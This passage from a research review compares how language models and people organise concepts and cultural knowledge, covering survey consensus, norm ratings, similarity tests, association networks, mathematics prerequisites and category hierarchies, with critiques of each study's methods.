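Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use the theory in a more conventional way, to measure agreement among people in the same country. Their human data comes from the World Values Survey and covers 10 countries and 12 domains. They asked 10 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, how someone from each country would answer 146 of the survey's questions. They gave each model six prompts, which produced 60 sets of model answers for each country.

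For each country and domain, they calculated the correlation between every two respondents' answers. The first eigenvalue's share of the total then shows how strongly the respondents agree. They did this separately for people and models, and estimated each group's consensus answer to every question by giving more weight to respondents with higher competence. Five of the domains show how much the results varied, averaged over the ten countries:

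| Domain | Models' and people's consensus answers match | First eigenvalue's share, models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 90% | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 84% | +0.17 |
| Science and technology | 42% | +0.18 |
| Ethical values | 42% | −0.16 |
| Happiness and well-being | 40% | −0.17 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually reached the same consensus as people but agreed more strongly. On science and technology, they also agreed more strongly than people did, but often on different answers. On well-being, they agreed less than people, mainly in the five countries with less ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece. The difference in agreement averaged −0.31 in those countries and −0.03 in the five more diverse ones. No other domain had a statistically significant difference between the two groups of countries.

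Some of the variation between domains may come from the questions. The corruption questions have four possible answers and the science questions have ten. Pothugunta and Lalor round each consensus to the nearest whole number before checking for a match, and a match is less likely on a longer scale. The well-being questions ask how often the respondent's family has recently gone without necessities such as food, medicine or shelter. Many people in rich countries would presumably answer "never" to all of them, and Pothugunta and Lalor note that the method can't estimate differences in competence when everyone gives the same answers.

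The models' agreement is also hard to compare with people's. Six sets of answers from the same model are less independent than answers from six people, and even different models learn from similar text. The first eigenvalue's share also tends to be higher in a small sample, even if everyone answers at random, which is one reason to use random-matrix tests. Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis for each prompt and each model, and still found a large effect of domain. Larger models generally had stronger agreement, so using them may make simulated populations too uniform.

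### Comparing models with measured norms

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) has a stronger human standard than the ranking of nine domains. It uses ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged how appropriate 15 behaviours would be in each of 10 situations. The ICML study did not cover large commercial models, but Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

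The models' estimates varied between societies only 43–49% as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues correlated the estimated and real ratings across societies for each combination of behaviour and situation, and the average correlation was only 0.23–0.33. Within a society, the models' ratings were more spread out than people's, so a reluctance to give extreme ratings doesn't explain the low variation between societies.

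Models make societies' everyday norms too similar, whereas the ICML study found that they make countries' food too different. Averaging variation across domains could hide both errors.

Even within the domain of norms, accuracy depended on the behaviour. All four models were most accurate about kissing and flirting, and much less accurate about ordinary behaviours like talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers may discuss cultural differences more explicitly when a behaviour can seem vulgar, which would give models more to learn from.

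When the prompt didn't name a society, the models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases, and second-closest in the fourth. But they weren't especially close to the ratings Americans gave in the survey.

The ICML study used only English prompts, which may have made its models look worse than they are. Eriksson and colleagues tested this for norms by repeating 30 of the scenarios in local languages for 16 societies. The average correlations rose by 0.04–0.12, and the differences between societies grew but were still too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation couldn't explain any difference between their ratings. None of the four models reproduced that difference in English or Arabic.

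## Is the structure the same whichever way the model is asked?

Replacing the whole test is a bigger change than asking a question in Arabic instead of English. For example, researchers can ask for a list of a crocodile's features instead of a rating of how similar crocodiles and lizards are. In the best-known experiment, such different tests revealed much the same organisation of concepts in people, but not in GPT-3. It is unclear whether newer models have the same problem. Part of the inconsistency comes from the tests, because some measure a model's concepts more precisely than others.

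### Thirty words and three tests

Suresh and colleagues chose 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as cobra and toad, and 15 tools, such as chisel and vacuum cleaner. They took people's feature lists from an older Belgian study, in which 1,003 people wrote down features of everyday things and four raters judged which features were true of which things. For the triplet test, 18 Americans each chose 200 times which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Ten Americans also rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of words on a scale from 1 to 7.

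GPT-3 took the same tests. It listed features five times for each concept, which produced 580 different features. It then answered yes or no for every combination of feature and concept, including unlikely ones such as whether an alligator has wheels.

Each test gave a map of the 30 words, with similar words close together. The researchers compared pairs of maps using a Procrustes correlation, which shifts, turns, flips and resizes one map until its points lie as close as possible to the same words on the other. The squared correlation is roughly the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for, so a score of 1 means the maps match perfectly.

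| Tests compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplet choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Feature lists and pair ratings | 0.84 | Below 0.5 |
| Triplet choices and pair ratings | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may lack a stable "core" of concepts behind its answers. They suggest this is because a language model's representation of a word always depends on the text around it.

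A simpler explanation, that GPT-3 was bad at rating pairs, also fits the numbers. Both of its low scores involve the ratings, and its best score, 0.72, equals the lowest human score. Its feature lists accounted for 78–89% of the variation in each of the three human maps and its triplet choices for 69–82%, but its pair ratings accounted for only 14–51%. If GPT-3 had no stable concepts at all, it would be odd for two of its three maps to resemble people's so closely.

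Ratings are a difficult test for people too. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of similarity judgements, explains that researchers often prefer triplets because people differ in how they use a numerical scale. Averaging ten people's ratings reduces this problem, but GPT-3 apparently rated each pair only once.

Some models of the time couldn't do the triplet test properly and gave answers that reveal little about how they organise reptiles. Google's FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2 both chose "alligator" over "spanner" as closer in meaning to "shovel". FLAN-UL2 answered "Dangerous" when it had to choose between "caiman" and "crocodile".

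### Two groups that are hard to confuse

The choice of concepts makes high scores easy to get. Tools and reptiles are so different that the gap between them dominates most maps. If this gap accounted for 90% of the spread in each of two maps, their squared Procrustes correlation would be slightly above 0.8 even if the arrangements within each group were completely unrelated. The human scores of 0.72 and 0.84 could therefore come almost entirely from the split between the two groups, and the human maps from triplets and ratings had little visible structure within either group.

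The same gap can also produce a low score. If it accounts for 90% of the spread in one map but only 50% in the other, the score falls to around 0.5, even though both maps divide the words in the same way. This would happen if, for instance, GPT-3 rated many pairs of tools as dissimilar.

GPT-3's feature data may also exaggerate the split. The model listed only 786 combinations of concept and feature on its own, but it answered yes to 7,845 of the 17,400 possible combinations (45%). If every feature applied to all the concepts in one group and none in the other, it would have answered yes to 50%. So GPT-3 may often have answered according to a concept's group, without distinguishing between concepts in the same group, such as a gecko and a crocodile.

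A better experiment would use many related domains and report agreement within each one. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of concepts might give a different result. They also asked models to reason step by step before answering. This made the models' maps more like people's, but only some models became more consistent across tests, and none came close to people's consistency.

### Are newer models more consistent?

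Nobody seems to have published a repeat of all three tests on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the original result as a fundamental difference between people and language models, even though that result came from older models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* tested 77 models, but only with triplets, so it can't show whether another test would give the same structure.

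*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) studied a narrower subject, emotion concepts, and found the opposite of the 2023 result. It compared people and language models on 15 emotions, using one response format that measured the differences between emotions directly and another that measured them indirectly. The models were more consistent across the two formats than people were, and different models agreed with each other more than random groups of people did.

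This consistency isn't necessarily a strength. The models separated emotions more sharply than people do, and sharp boundaries, like the one between tools and reptiles, are easier to reproduce in a second test. A model that treated anger and fear as completely separate would be very consistent but would not reflect how often they occur together.

There is also evidence of stability inside a model. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to name objects from descriptions, such as "moon" for Earth's natural satellite. Before each description, the prompt contained 1 to 120 solved examples about other objects. The researchers recorded the model's activations for every description and calculated how similar each concept was to every other.

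The table of similarities for one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the table for 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97, even though the examples were chosen at random. The model's accuracy rose at the same time, from 80% to 89%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a structure of concepts that doesn't depend on context.

The experiment shows that irrelevant examples hardly disturb the structure once there are enough of them to make the task clear. But it kept the task and the descriptions the same throughout, so it doesn't test for GPT-3's problem, which appeared when researchers switched from one kind of question to another.

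### Do a model's answers match its activations?

If a model has one underlying structure, different tests should all recover it, apart from measurement error. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) examined this using 5,000 common nouns and eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers used two tests. In the forced-choice test, they gave a model one word, such as "dog", with 16 others, and it picked the two most closely related to "dog". Over 313 rounds, every other noun in the list appeared once as an option. In the free-association test, they gave the model only "dog" and it produced five associations. They repeated this 126 times, so each test produced about 630 responses per word. Two words counted as similar if the model responded to them in similar ways.

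The researchers then compared these similarities with those between the model's activations for the same words. The correlation, averaged over models, layers and extraction methods, was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, so using only free association would give a much less accurate picture of the model.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to sparse data. In free association, a model gave only about 22 different words per cue on average, so many pairs of cues had few or no responses in common. If "dog" shares no associations with "bridge" or "tax", the method can't show which of them is closer to it. Forced choice includes comparisons between such distant words by design.

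Their results for close neighbours support this explanation. The researchers took the five words most similar to each noun in the activations and counted how many were also in the top five from each test. The overlap was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association, compared with about 0.1% by chance. So free association matches the activations nearly as well as forced choice does for the closest relations, but less well when the comparison includes more distant ones.

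We can't infer from the two correlations how closely the tests agree with each other. If two measures have correlations of 0.43 and 0.18 with a third, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.81 to 0.97. The two tests may recover mostly the same part of the model's structure or quite different parts.

The activations don't provide a single fixed standard either. Their correlation with forced choice was 0.35 when the researchers averaged each word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they took the activations from the instructions for either test. A model's internal structure also resembled other models' internal structures (0.74) much more than its own answers. When the researchers already had the other models' similarities and two older sets of word vectors, adding the model's own answers raised the share of variation they could predict from 56.9% to only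 58.7%.

### Building a network from free associations

Free association also produces graphs directly, without comparing response patterns. Abramski and colleagues built such graphs from the answers of Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, and used the same cue words and steps to build one from a large survey of people.

They made the edges undirected by keeping the larger weight whenever two words were linked both ways, so 20 responses of "cat" to "dog" and 25 of "dog" to "cat" became one edge of weight 25. They then deleted words not in WordNet and associations that occurred only once, and kept the largest connected piece.

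This filtering changes how people and models compare:

| Network | Edges before filtering | Edges after | Average degree before | Average degree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,164,026 | 317,344 | 20.0 | 26.1 |
| Mistral | 417,697 | 199,103 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 | 770,458 | 546,866 | 14.6 | 28.1 |

Before filtering, the human network had the most edges and the highest average degree, but afterwards Llama 3's network had both. The filter removed 73% of the human edges and only 29% of Llama 3's. In a group of a hundred people, many associations are given by only one person, and the filter treats all of these as noise. That is reasonable for typing errors, but some are real personal associations. A researcher could conclude that Llama 3's concepts are either more or less densely linked than people's, depending on whether they measured the networks before or after filtering.

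The models' networks also lack many human links. Haiku's network had only 77,698 edges even before filtering, so it must lack at least three-quarters of the edges in the filtered human network. Mistral's must lack at least 37%. The true figures are probably higher, since these assume that every link in a model's network is also in the human one.

A model may connect two words even when its network has no link between them. Haiku produced only 15,275 different responses, compared with people's 116,640, because it tended to give the same few answers each time. It might recognise a link between "dog" and "loyalty" if asked, yet never produce it among its three most likely associations.

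*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared human association networks with those of a Mistral, a Llama and a Haiku model, using three lists of words that psychologists use to describe personality, stereotypes and moral values. The human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words. Both kinds of network had a small-world structure, with short paths and high clustering. Their groups of closely linked words overlapped more than expected by chance, but only partially, and the overlap depended on the model, the word list and the algorithm that found the groups.

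A shared small-world structure is weak evidence that two networks agree, because networks can have this structure while linking quite different words. Steyvers and Tenenbaum found it in a thesaurus as well as in people's word associations.

### Networks from lists of words

Another way to build a network is to give people a fluency test, in which they list as many animals as they can in a minute. Edges are based on how often the same people mention both words. If 40 people out of 100 mention "lion", 10 mention "tiger", and 8 mention both, the cosine similarity of the two words is 8 / √(40 × 10) = 0.4. If the words were unrelated, we would expect four people to mention both, giving a similarity of 0.2.

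This method works poorly if everyone gives nearly the same list. Two unrelated words that each appear in 90% of lists have an expected similarity of 0.9 because they are so common. The method needs lists that differ from person to person, and lists from models vary little.

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, compared the variety of words beginning with F that people and models listed. Each model received the age, education and word count of 106 participants, one at a time, and produced a list for each. The participants produced 476 different words between them. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 110. Mixing answers from many models didn't help, because their vocabularies overlapped so much.

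Qiu and colleagues asked people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list words that start with F, then built a network for each from the 197 words that both had produced. The clustering coefficient was 0.42 for people and 0.37 for Claude, and the average path length was 5.32 and 4.40. The word similarities used to build the two networks had a correlation of only 0.22, so Claude linked the same words in a largely different way. But listing words by first letter is mostly a search by spelling and sound, so these results provide little evidence about how Claude organises meanings.

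Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, used tests that depend more on meaning. They had 81 psychology students and 81 separate ChatGPT-4o chats list animals, list fruit and vegetables, and give associations to "building" and "notebook". ChatGPT's network had longer paths than the students' and was more modular (more clearly divided into groups), which they interpret as a sign of rigid organisation. They also cite an earlier study of animal names, by Wang and colleagues, that had similar results.

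### A test against random networks

For *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge*, Haim, Haim and colleagues (2026) collected data from 518 people, mostly university students, in Austria, the United States, Singapore and Italy. They also created simulated participants by giving a language model each person's nationality, age, gender and field of study.

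One test used free association with ten cue words, including "biology", "art" and "school". The researchers compared the clustering in each network with that of random networks in which every word kept the same number of links. In Austria, the United States and Singapore, people's networks were much more clustered than the random ones (p < 0.001). In Italy, where the sample was smallest, the difference was not significant. The simulated participants' networks were no more clustered than random ones for any of the four countries.

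Haim and colleagues take this to mean that people's clusters reflect real associations, while the model's are by-products of how many links each word has. However, their test covers very little of either structure. Every link joins a cue to a response, so three words can form a triangle only if at least two of them are cues. All the clustering therefore depends on links among the ten cues, which form only 45 pairs. People create one of these links when they answer "chemistry" to "biology". A model that answered "cells" and "evolution" instead would have almost no clustering, even if it associated biology strongly with chemistry.

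The simulated participants also came from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters). The researchers included it only as a baseline for the human data and say they do not aim to draw conclusions about AI systems in general.

### Are models' networks more modular than people's?

Studies disagree about whether models have more or less modular networks than people. They disagree about path length too:

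| Study | Model | Modularity, people | Modularity, model | Path length, people | Path length, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domanti and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 3.3–3.4 | 4.4 |
| Haim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 5.3 | 4.4 |

The models may really differ from each other, but the studies also used different methods, and these could produce the disagreement on their own.

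Network size is probably one cause. Haim and colleagues' simulated participants gave less varied answers than people, so their networks were smaller, with an average of 310 words compared with 420. In one case, the more creative half of the Singaporean students produced a network of 145 school-related words, while the matching simulated group produced one of 28. Smaller networks tend to have shorter paths and lower modularity. This is visible in the human data alone, when the researchers split people by how many words they produced:

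| Human networks | Words | Modularity | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists, more productive half | 145 | 0.73 | 4.3 |
| Word lists, less productive half | 89 | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| Sentence chains, more productive half | 92 | 0.65 | 3.5 |
| Sentence chains, less productive half | 50 | 0.57 | 2.7 |

The model's network is smaller, so we would expect its lower modularity and shorter paths even if the model organised its concepts exactly as people do. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only shared words, but this left out 59% of the words people gave, including every word Claude never produced.

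The choice of test matters even more. Among the more creative Austrian students, modularity was 0.75 for the network from lists of school-related words and 0.41 for the one from short essays. That gap is about six times the gap between people and the model in the same study. The researchers also compared the spectra of the networks from different tests and found that most were too different to merge without losing information. So people's networks also change with the test, at least when the method of drawing the edges changes too.

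Pruning has a strong effect on clustering. All three studies pruned at least some of their networks with the same filter, TMFG. It starts with four strongly related words and adds the others one at a time, linking each to three words that already form a triangle. A network of n words therefore has 3n − 6 edges and 3n − 8 triangles, whatever the data. When Haim and colleagues split people by creativity, all 32 human networks built with TMFG had a clustering coefficient between 0.68 and 0.74. Domanti and colleagues' networks also fell in this range, at 0.705 for ChatGPT and 0.710–0.715 for students.

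Haim and colleagues used the same filter again after splitting people by how many words they produced, but reported average coefficients of only 0.23–0.29. These values, like Qiu and colleagues' 0.42 and 0.37, probably come from another version of the coefficient, which divides the number of triangles in the whole network by the number there could be. If so, both of Qiu and colleagues' networks have exactly 583 triangles, because both have 197 words. Claude's lower score would then mean only that its network has bigger hubs, which create more places where a triangle could be. Bigger hubs would also explain its shorter paths.

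The statistical tests in two of these studies make small differences look more certain than they are. Qiu et al. and Domanti et al. each drew 1,000 random half-networks from every network and treated them as separate observations. This is why a difference of 0.005 in clustering between ChatGPT and the less creative students has a p-value below 0.001. Drawing more half-networks would lower the p-value further, even though it would add no new answers from people or models.

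The prompts also differed. Domanti and colleagues gave every chat the same instructions, so the lists varied only because ChatGPT picks its words with some randomness. Haim and colleagues described a different person each time and encouraged creative answers. Settings outside the prompt can also alter the network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 226 different F words in its ordinary mode, but only 137 when Qiu and colleagues let it reason before answering.

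## Does a model's knowledge respect prerequisites and hierarchies?

Language models often answer a mathematics question correctly but fail simpler questions that it builds on. This may reflect scattered mistakes more than missing basic knowledge. The models' activations also contain rough hierarchies of categories, such as robin, bird and animal, but tests recover these relationships less reliably when the categories are several steps apart.

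In a directed concept graph, an edge from addition to multiplication can mean that a student must know addition first, and an edge from robin to bird can mean that a robin is a kind of bird. Both relations are partial orders, which means that they are transitive (if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C) and that two different concepts can't each come before the other. The order is partial because many pairs, like fractions and angles, have no required order.

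### Knowledge spaces

Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, uses a partial order to describe what a student can know. A student's knowledge state is the set of concepts they have mastered. A valid state is closed under prerequisites, meaning that it includes all the prerequisites of every concept in it. The valid states form the knowledge space.

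Suppose that multiplication requires addition, and that long division requires both multiplication and subtraction. These four concepts have 16 possible subsets, but only 7 are valid states, meaning that they include the prerequisites of every concept in them. For example, a student might know only addition and multiplication, but can't know only long division. Teaching software uses a map of these states to decide what a student should study next.

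Later versions of the theory also estimate the probabilities of careless errors and lucky guesses. Cui and colleagues used the simpler version to test models, with real students for comparison.

### A test on school mathematics

The test uses 4,118 questions from a Chinese online learning platform, translated into English, and the answer records of 18,066 students. The 480 concepts and the dependencies between them come from New York State's mathematics standards. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each question with the concepts it requires, usually one. Question A counts as a prerequisite of question B if every concept in A comes before some concept in B. On average, a question has 16.4 prerequisites.

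The main measure is the prerequisite satisfaction ratio, which is the share of a question's prerequisites that a model gets right, given that it gets the question itself right. If a model solves one question and 3 of its 4 prerequisites, and another question and all 16 of its prerequisites, the ratios are 0.75 and 1. Cui and colleagues average the ratios in two ways. The average used here pools all the prerequisites, which gives 19/20, or 0.95, in this example.

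| | Accuracy | Average ratio | Correct answers with all prerequisites met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.638 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.771 | 0.828 | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 0.862 | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 48.2% |
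| Students | 0.796 | 0.936 | 72.7% |

Students met all the prerequisites for 72.7% of their correct answers, compared with 48.2% for the best model. But five of the eight models were nearly as accurate as the students or more accurate. Cui and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is fragmented and doesn't follow a human-like structure.

Some of the prerequisites are doubtful, because GPT-4.1-mini correctly labelled only 79% of the 400 questions that the researchers checked by hand. For instance, it labelled a puzzle about planting trees along a road with the concept of measuring an object's length using copies of a shorter one. The puzzle then became a prerequisite for any question that builds on measuring length, though it is probably harder than many of them. But bad labels don't explain the gap between students and models, because on the questions with verified labels, students met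 all the prerequisites 81.6% of the time and the best model 55.7%.

### Are the models' mistakes related to prerequisites?

The satisfaction ratio, like homophily, means little without a chance baseline. If a model's mistakes were unrelated to prerequisites, its average ratio would roughly equal its accuracy. The four most accurate models have ratios only slightly above their accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini has a ratio of 0.862 and an accuracy of 0.850, and the other three have similar gaps. Prerequisite questions are probably a bit easier than average, which could explain such a small difference. The weaker models' ratios are 0.06–0.08 above their accuracy, and the students' ratio is 0.14 above theirs.

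GPT-4.1-mini, however, met all the prerequisites for 28% of its correct answers. A model with 85% accuracy would have only a 7% chance of getting 16 unrelated questions right (0.85¹⁶ ≈ 0.07), so GPT-4.1-mini's successes seem to be correlated.

However, 16.4 is an average, and a model is much more likely to meet all of a question's prerequisites when there are few of them. If half the questions had 2 prerequisites and half had 31, the average would be about the same, but a model with 85% accuracy would meet all of a question's prerequisites 36% of the time by chance. So 28% could be above or below chance, depending on how the prerequisites are spread across questions. Researchers could settle this with a null model, by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty and recalculating both measures.

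Scattered mistakes also fit earlier research. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) tested models on pairs of easier and harder problems. GPT-4 was the most consistent, with a score of 92.2%, and its failures on easy problems included misreading the question and being distracted by irrelevant information. A model may make such errors even when it has the skill being tested, such as addition.

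### How consistent are the students?

The students' results are harder to interpret than the models' because each student answered only some of the questions, while every model answered all of them. *XES3G5M* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the data, reports that the students were third-graders who gave an average of 307 answers each, and that the full collection had 7,652 questions. A typical student therefore answered at most about 4% of them.

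Cui and colleagues don't explain how they treated questions that a student never tried. They can't have counted these questions as failures, because the students' average ratio would then be far below 0.936.

The students' ratios may leave out prerequisites a student hadn't tried, though this doesn't fit the data very well. If they do, a student who had tried only two of a question's 16 prerequisites would need just two correct answers to satisfy all of them, which is much easier than what the models had to do. But a student who had tried only one prerequisite and missed it would have a ratio of 0, so low ratios should be fairly common. Fewer than 0.01% of the students' ratios were below 0.2.

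Another possibility is that the researchers combined students' answers, as they did in a different part of the study, where a group "knows" a question if its average accuracy on that question is above 50%. This hides individual mistakes. If every student had an 80% chance of getting each question right, regardless of their other answers, a large group would know every question and have a perfect ratio. A model's individual mistakes do count in its ratio. Until we know how the researchers calculated the figure, 72.7% is a poor standard for judging models.

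### Worked examples and shared gaps

Cui and colleagues also tested whether models benefit from seeing prerequisites. They put three solved problems in the prompt before each of 1,417 questions. These were prerequisites of the question, problems that required the same concept, problems with similar wording and content, or random problems.

Problems with the same concept or similar content helped the most. Prerequisites raised Qwen3-Next 80B's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 0.7, and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 0.6. Each change amounts to only 7 to 10 questions. For Qwen2.5 32B, random problems helped just as much as prerequisites.

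Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that models match patterns instead of building on more basic knowledge. But a model that can already add would gain little from a solved addition problem, however its knowledge is organised. A student about to do long division would probably also prefer an example of long division. A better test would give a model solved examples of only the prerequisites it had failed.

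In the last part of the study, the researchers asked whether models might have an order of their own. If mathematical knowledge is cumulative, a stronger model should know nearly everything that a weaker one does. To measure this, they divided the number of questions that both models got right by the number that the weaker model got right. They then adjusted for chance, since a model with 80% accuracy should get about 80% of any set of questions right:

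normalised overlap = (overlap − stronger model's accuracy) / (1 − stronger model's accuracy)

Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, another gets 60 right, and the two have 54 correct answers in common. The overlap is 54/60 = 0.9, and the normalised overlap is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A normalised score of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means the stronger model gets every question right that the weaker one does.

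The overlap score between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.38. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered about 91% of the questions Claude got right, compared with 85% expected by chance. Open models overlapped more with each other, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Groups of weak, average and strong students overlapped almost perfectly, but a group counts as knowing a question if its average accuracy on it is above 50%, which gives groups an advantage over single models.

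The overlap score also doesn't use prerequisites. If some questions are hard for everyone, weaker learners will mostly succeed on questions that stronger ones also get right, even if no concept depends on any other. So high overlap is weak evidence of a hierarchy, and low overlap between two accurate models may just mean that they make different slips.

### Should human prerequisites apply to a machine?

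Cui and colleagues argue that mathematical dependencies come from the logic of mathematics, not from human psychology. This is their reply to the objection that a language model might learn concepts in a different order from students without being less reliable.

This is convincing when one calculation is a step in another, as 3 + 3 is in 3 × 3. It is less convincing for a school curriculum, where the order of topics also reflects what children find easy and how teachers like to introduce things. A model could learn to use decimals correctly from prices and measurements without much practice at fractions. Researchers could separate the two cases by checking whether a model's solution uses the prerequisite that it fails elsewhere.

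Models do seem able to identify human prerequisites. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* (2025) found that models including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list the prerequisites for a given skill, and that their lists closely matched those of experts. So a model may be able to describe a subject's prerequisite order correctly even if its own successes and failures don't follow that order.

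### From attributes to categories

The other kind of directed edge, "is a kind of", is easier to define without a curriculum. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, derives categories from a table of objects and their attributes:

| | Flies | Swims | Has feathers | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eagle** | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Duck** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Penguin** | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Salmon** | | ✓ | | ✓ |

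A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes. Duck and penguin form a concept with "swims", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". They don't form one with just "swims" and "lays eggs", because salmon has those attributes too.

This table has six formal concepts. One concept is a kind of another if its objects are a subset of the other's, which also means it has all of the other's attributes. The swimming birds are therefore both a kind of bird and a kind of swimmer. A tree couldn't represent this, because each category in a tree has only one parent. The concepts form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a largest category that falls under both and a smallest category that contains both. For birds and swimmers, these are the swimming birds and the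 egg-layers.

In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) built such tables from BERT and related models, which learn by predicting hidden words in a sentence. They used templates such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___", filled in one blank, and recorded the probability of each possible word for the other. They combined the results from three templates, rescaled them, and ticked each cell whose value exceeded a threshold.

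One version of BERT ranked the right answer first 75% of the time for regions and their official languages, but only 8% of the time for animals and their behaviour. The researchers also tested whether the models could identify which objects belong to each formal concept. The best F1 scores were 0.71 for regions, 0.65 for animals and 0.61 for diseases and their symptoms. The disease score came from BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, while ordinary BERT scored close to zero.

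These scores measure how accurate the table is. They don't show whether the model has a lattice, because formal concept analysis turns any table into a valid lattice, even one filled in at random. The lattice for regions did contain some sensible categories with no common name, such as places where people speak both German and French, but Xiong and Staab didn't compare its overall order with a reference.

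*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) made that comparison for three newer models, using WordNet's categories of animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o listed attributes for each category and labelled which objects had them. Xiong then used these labels to find a direction in each model's activations for each attribute, so that objects with the attribute lay further along it than objects without. Xiong counted one concept as a kind of another if it scored highly on the other's strongest attributes.

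The results agreed moderately well with WordNet. F1 scores ranged from 57% for plants in Mistral 7B to 77% for animals in Llama 3.1 8B, while random directions mostly scored around 50%. Animals, plants and food generally scored higher than events and cognition, perhaps because they have more concrete attributes. Larger Llama models improved most on the abstract domains.

Some of this structure may come from GPT-4o, which chose attributes useful for classification. The method also made mistakes. When Xiong combined "dog" and "wolf" to find things that fall under both, the top results included "terrier" and "beagle", which are dogs but not wolves.

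### Are category judgements transitive?

If a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a robin is an animal. Early tests found that models only partly respect this rule. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) checked whether models that correctly judged the first two statements in such a chain also accepted the third. GPT models did better than BERT and T5, but all were sometimes inconsistent. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow doesn't have feet.

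People aren't always consistent about categories either. Many would call a car seat a kind of chair and a chair a kind of furniture, but would hesitate to call a car seat furniture. A category's typical properties also don't hold for every member, since penguins are birds but can't fly. Tests of models therefore need to compare them with people or use strictly defined categories.

Other researchers look for transitivity in activations. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Lin and Ng, who trained a probe on BERT's activations. When the probe recognised both of the shorter links, it also recognised the longer one about 80% of the time. But its training data included longer links, so it could have learned them directly. The study of WordNet trees by Aspillaga and colleagues has the same problem.

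Cao and colleagues trained their probes only on direct links, such as robin to bird, and tested them on links of two to nine steps. They subtracted the scores of probes trained on random vectors, so a score of 0 means the model's activations worked no better than random vectors. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with a score of 0.25 for direct links from a word to its broader category and an average of 0.15 for the longer ones. Its scores stayed above 0.10 up to six steps, then fell below zero at nine. LLaDA, which also has 8 billion parameters, averaged −0.02 for the longer links.

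These low scores may come from the probes rather than from a lack of transitivity in the models. The probes also had trouble with direct links, so they had little basis for detecting indirect ones. Every "kind of" example in their training was a single step, so they may have learned to detect only concepts one level above. They would then miss the link between robin and animal even if the model represents the relation well.

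### Learning an invented hierarchy

With real categories, it is hard to know whether a model infers that robins are animals or has read it. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing eight entities with made-up names and arranging them in a tree with three levels of branching. The tree never appeared in the text. The models saw only sentences linking entities to properties, and entities in the same category shared more properties. The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, where they made up about 2–4% of the text.

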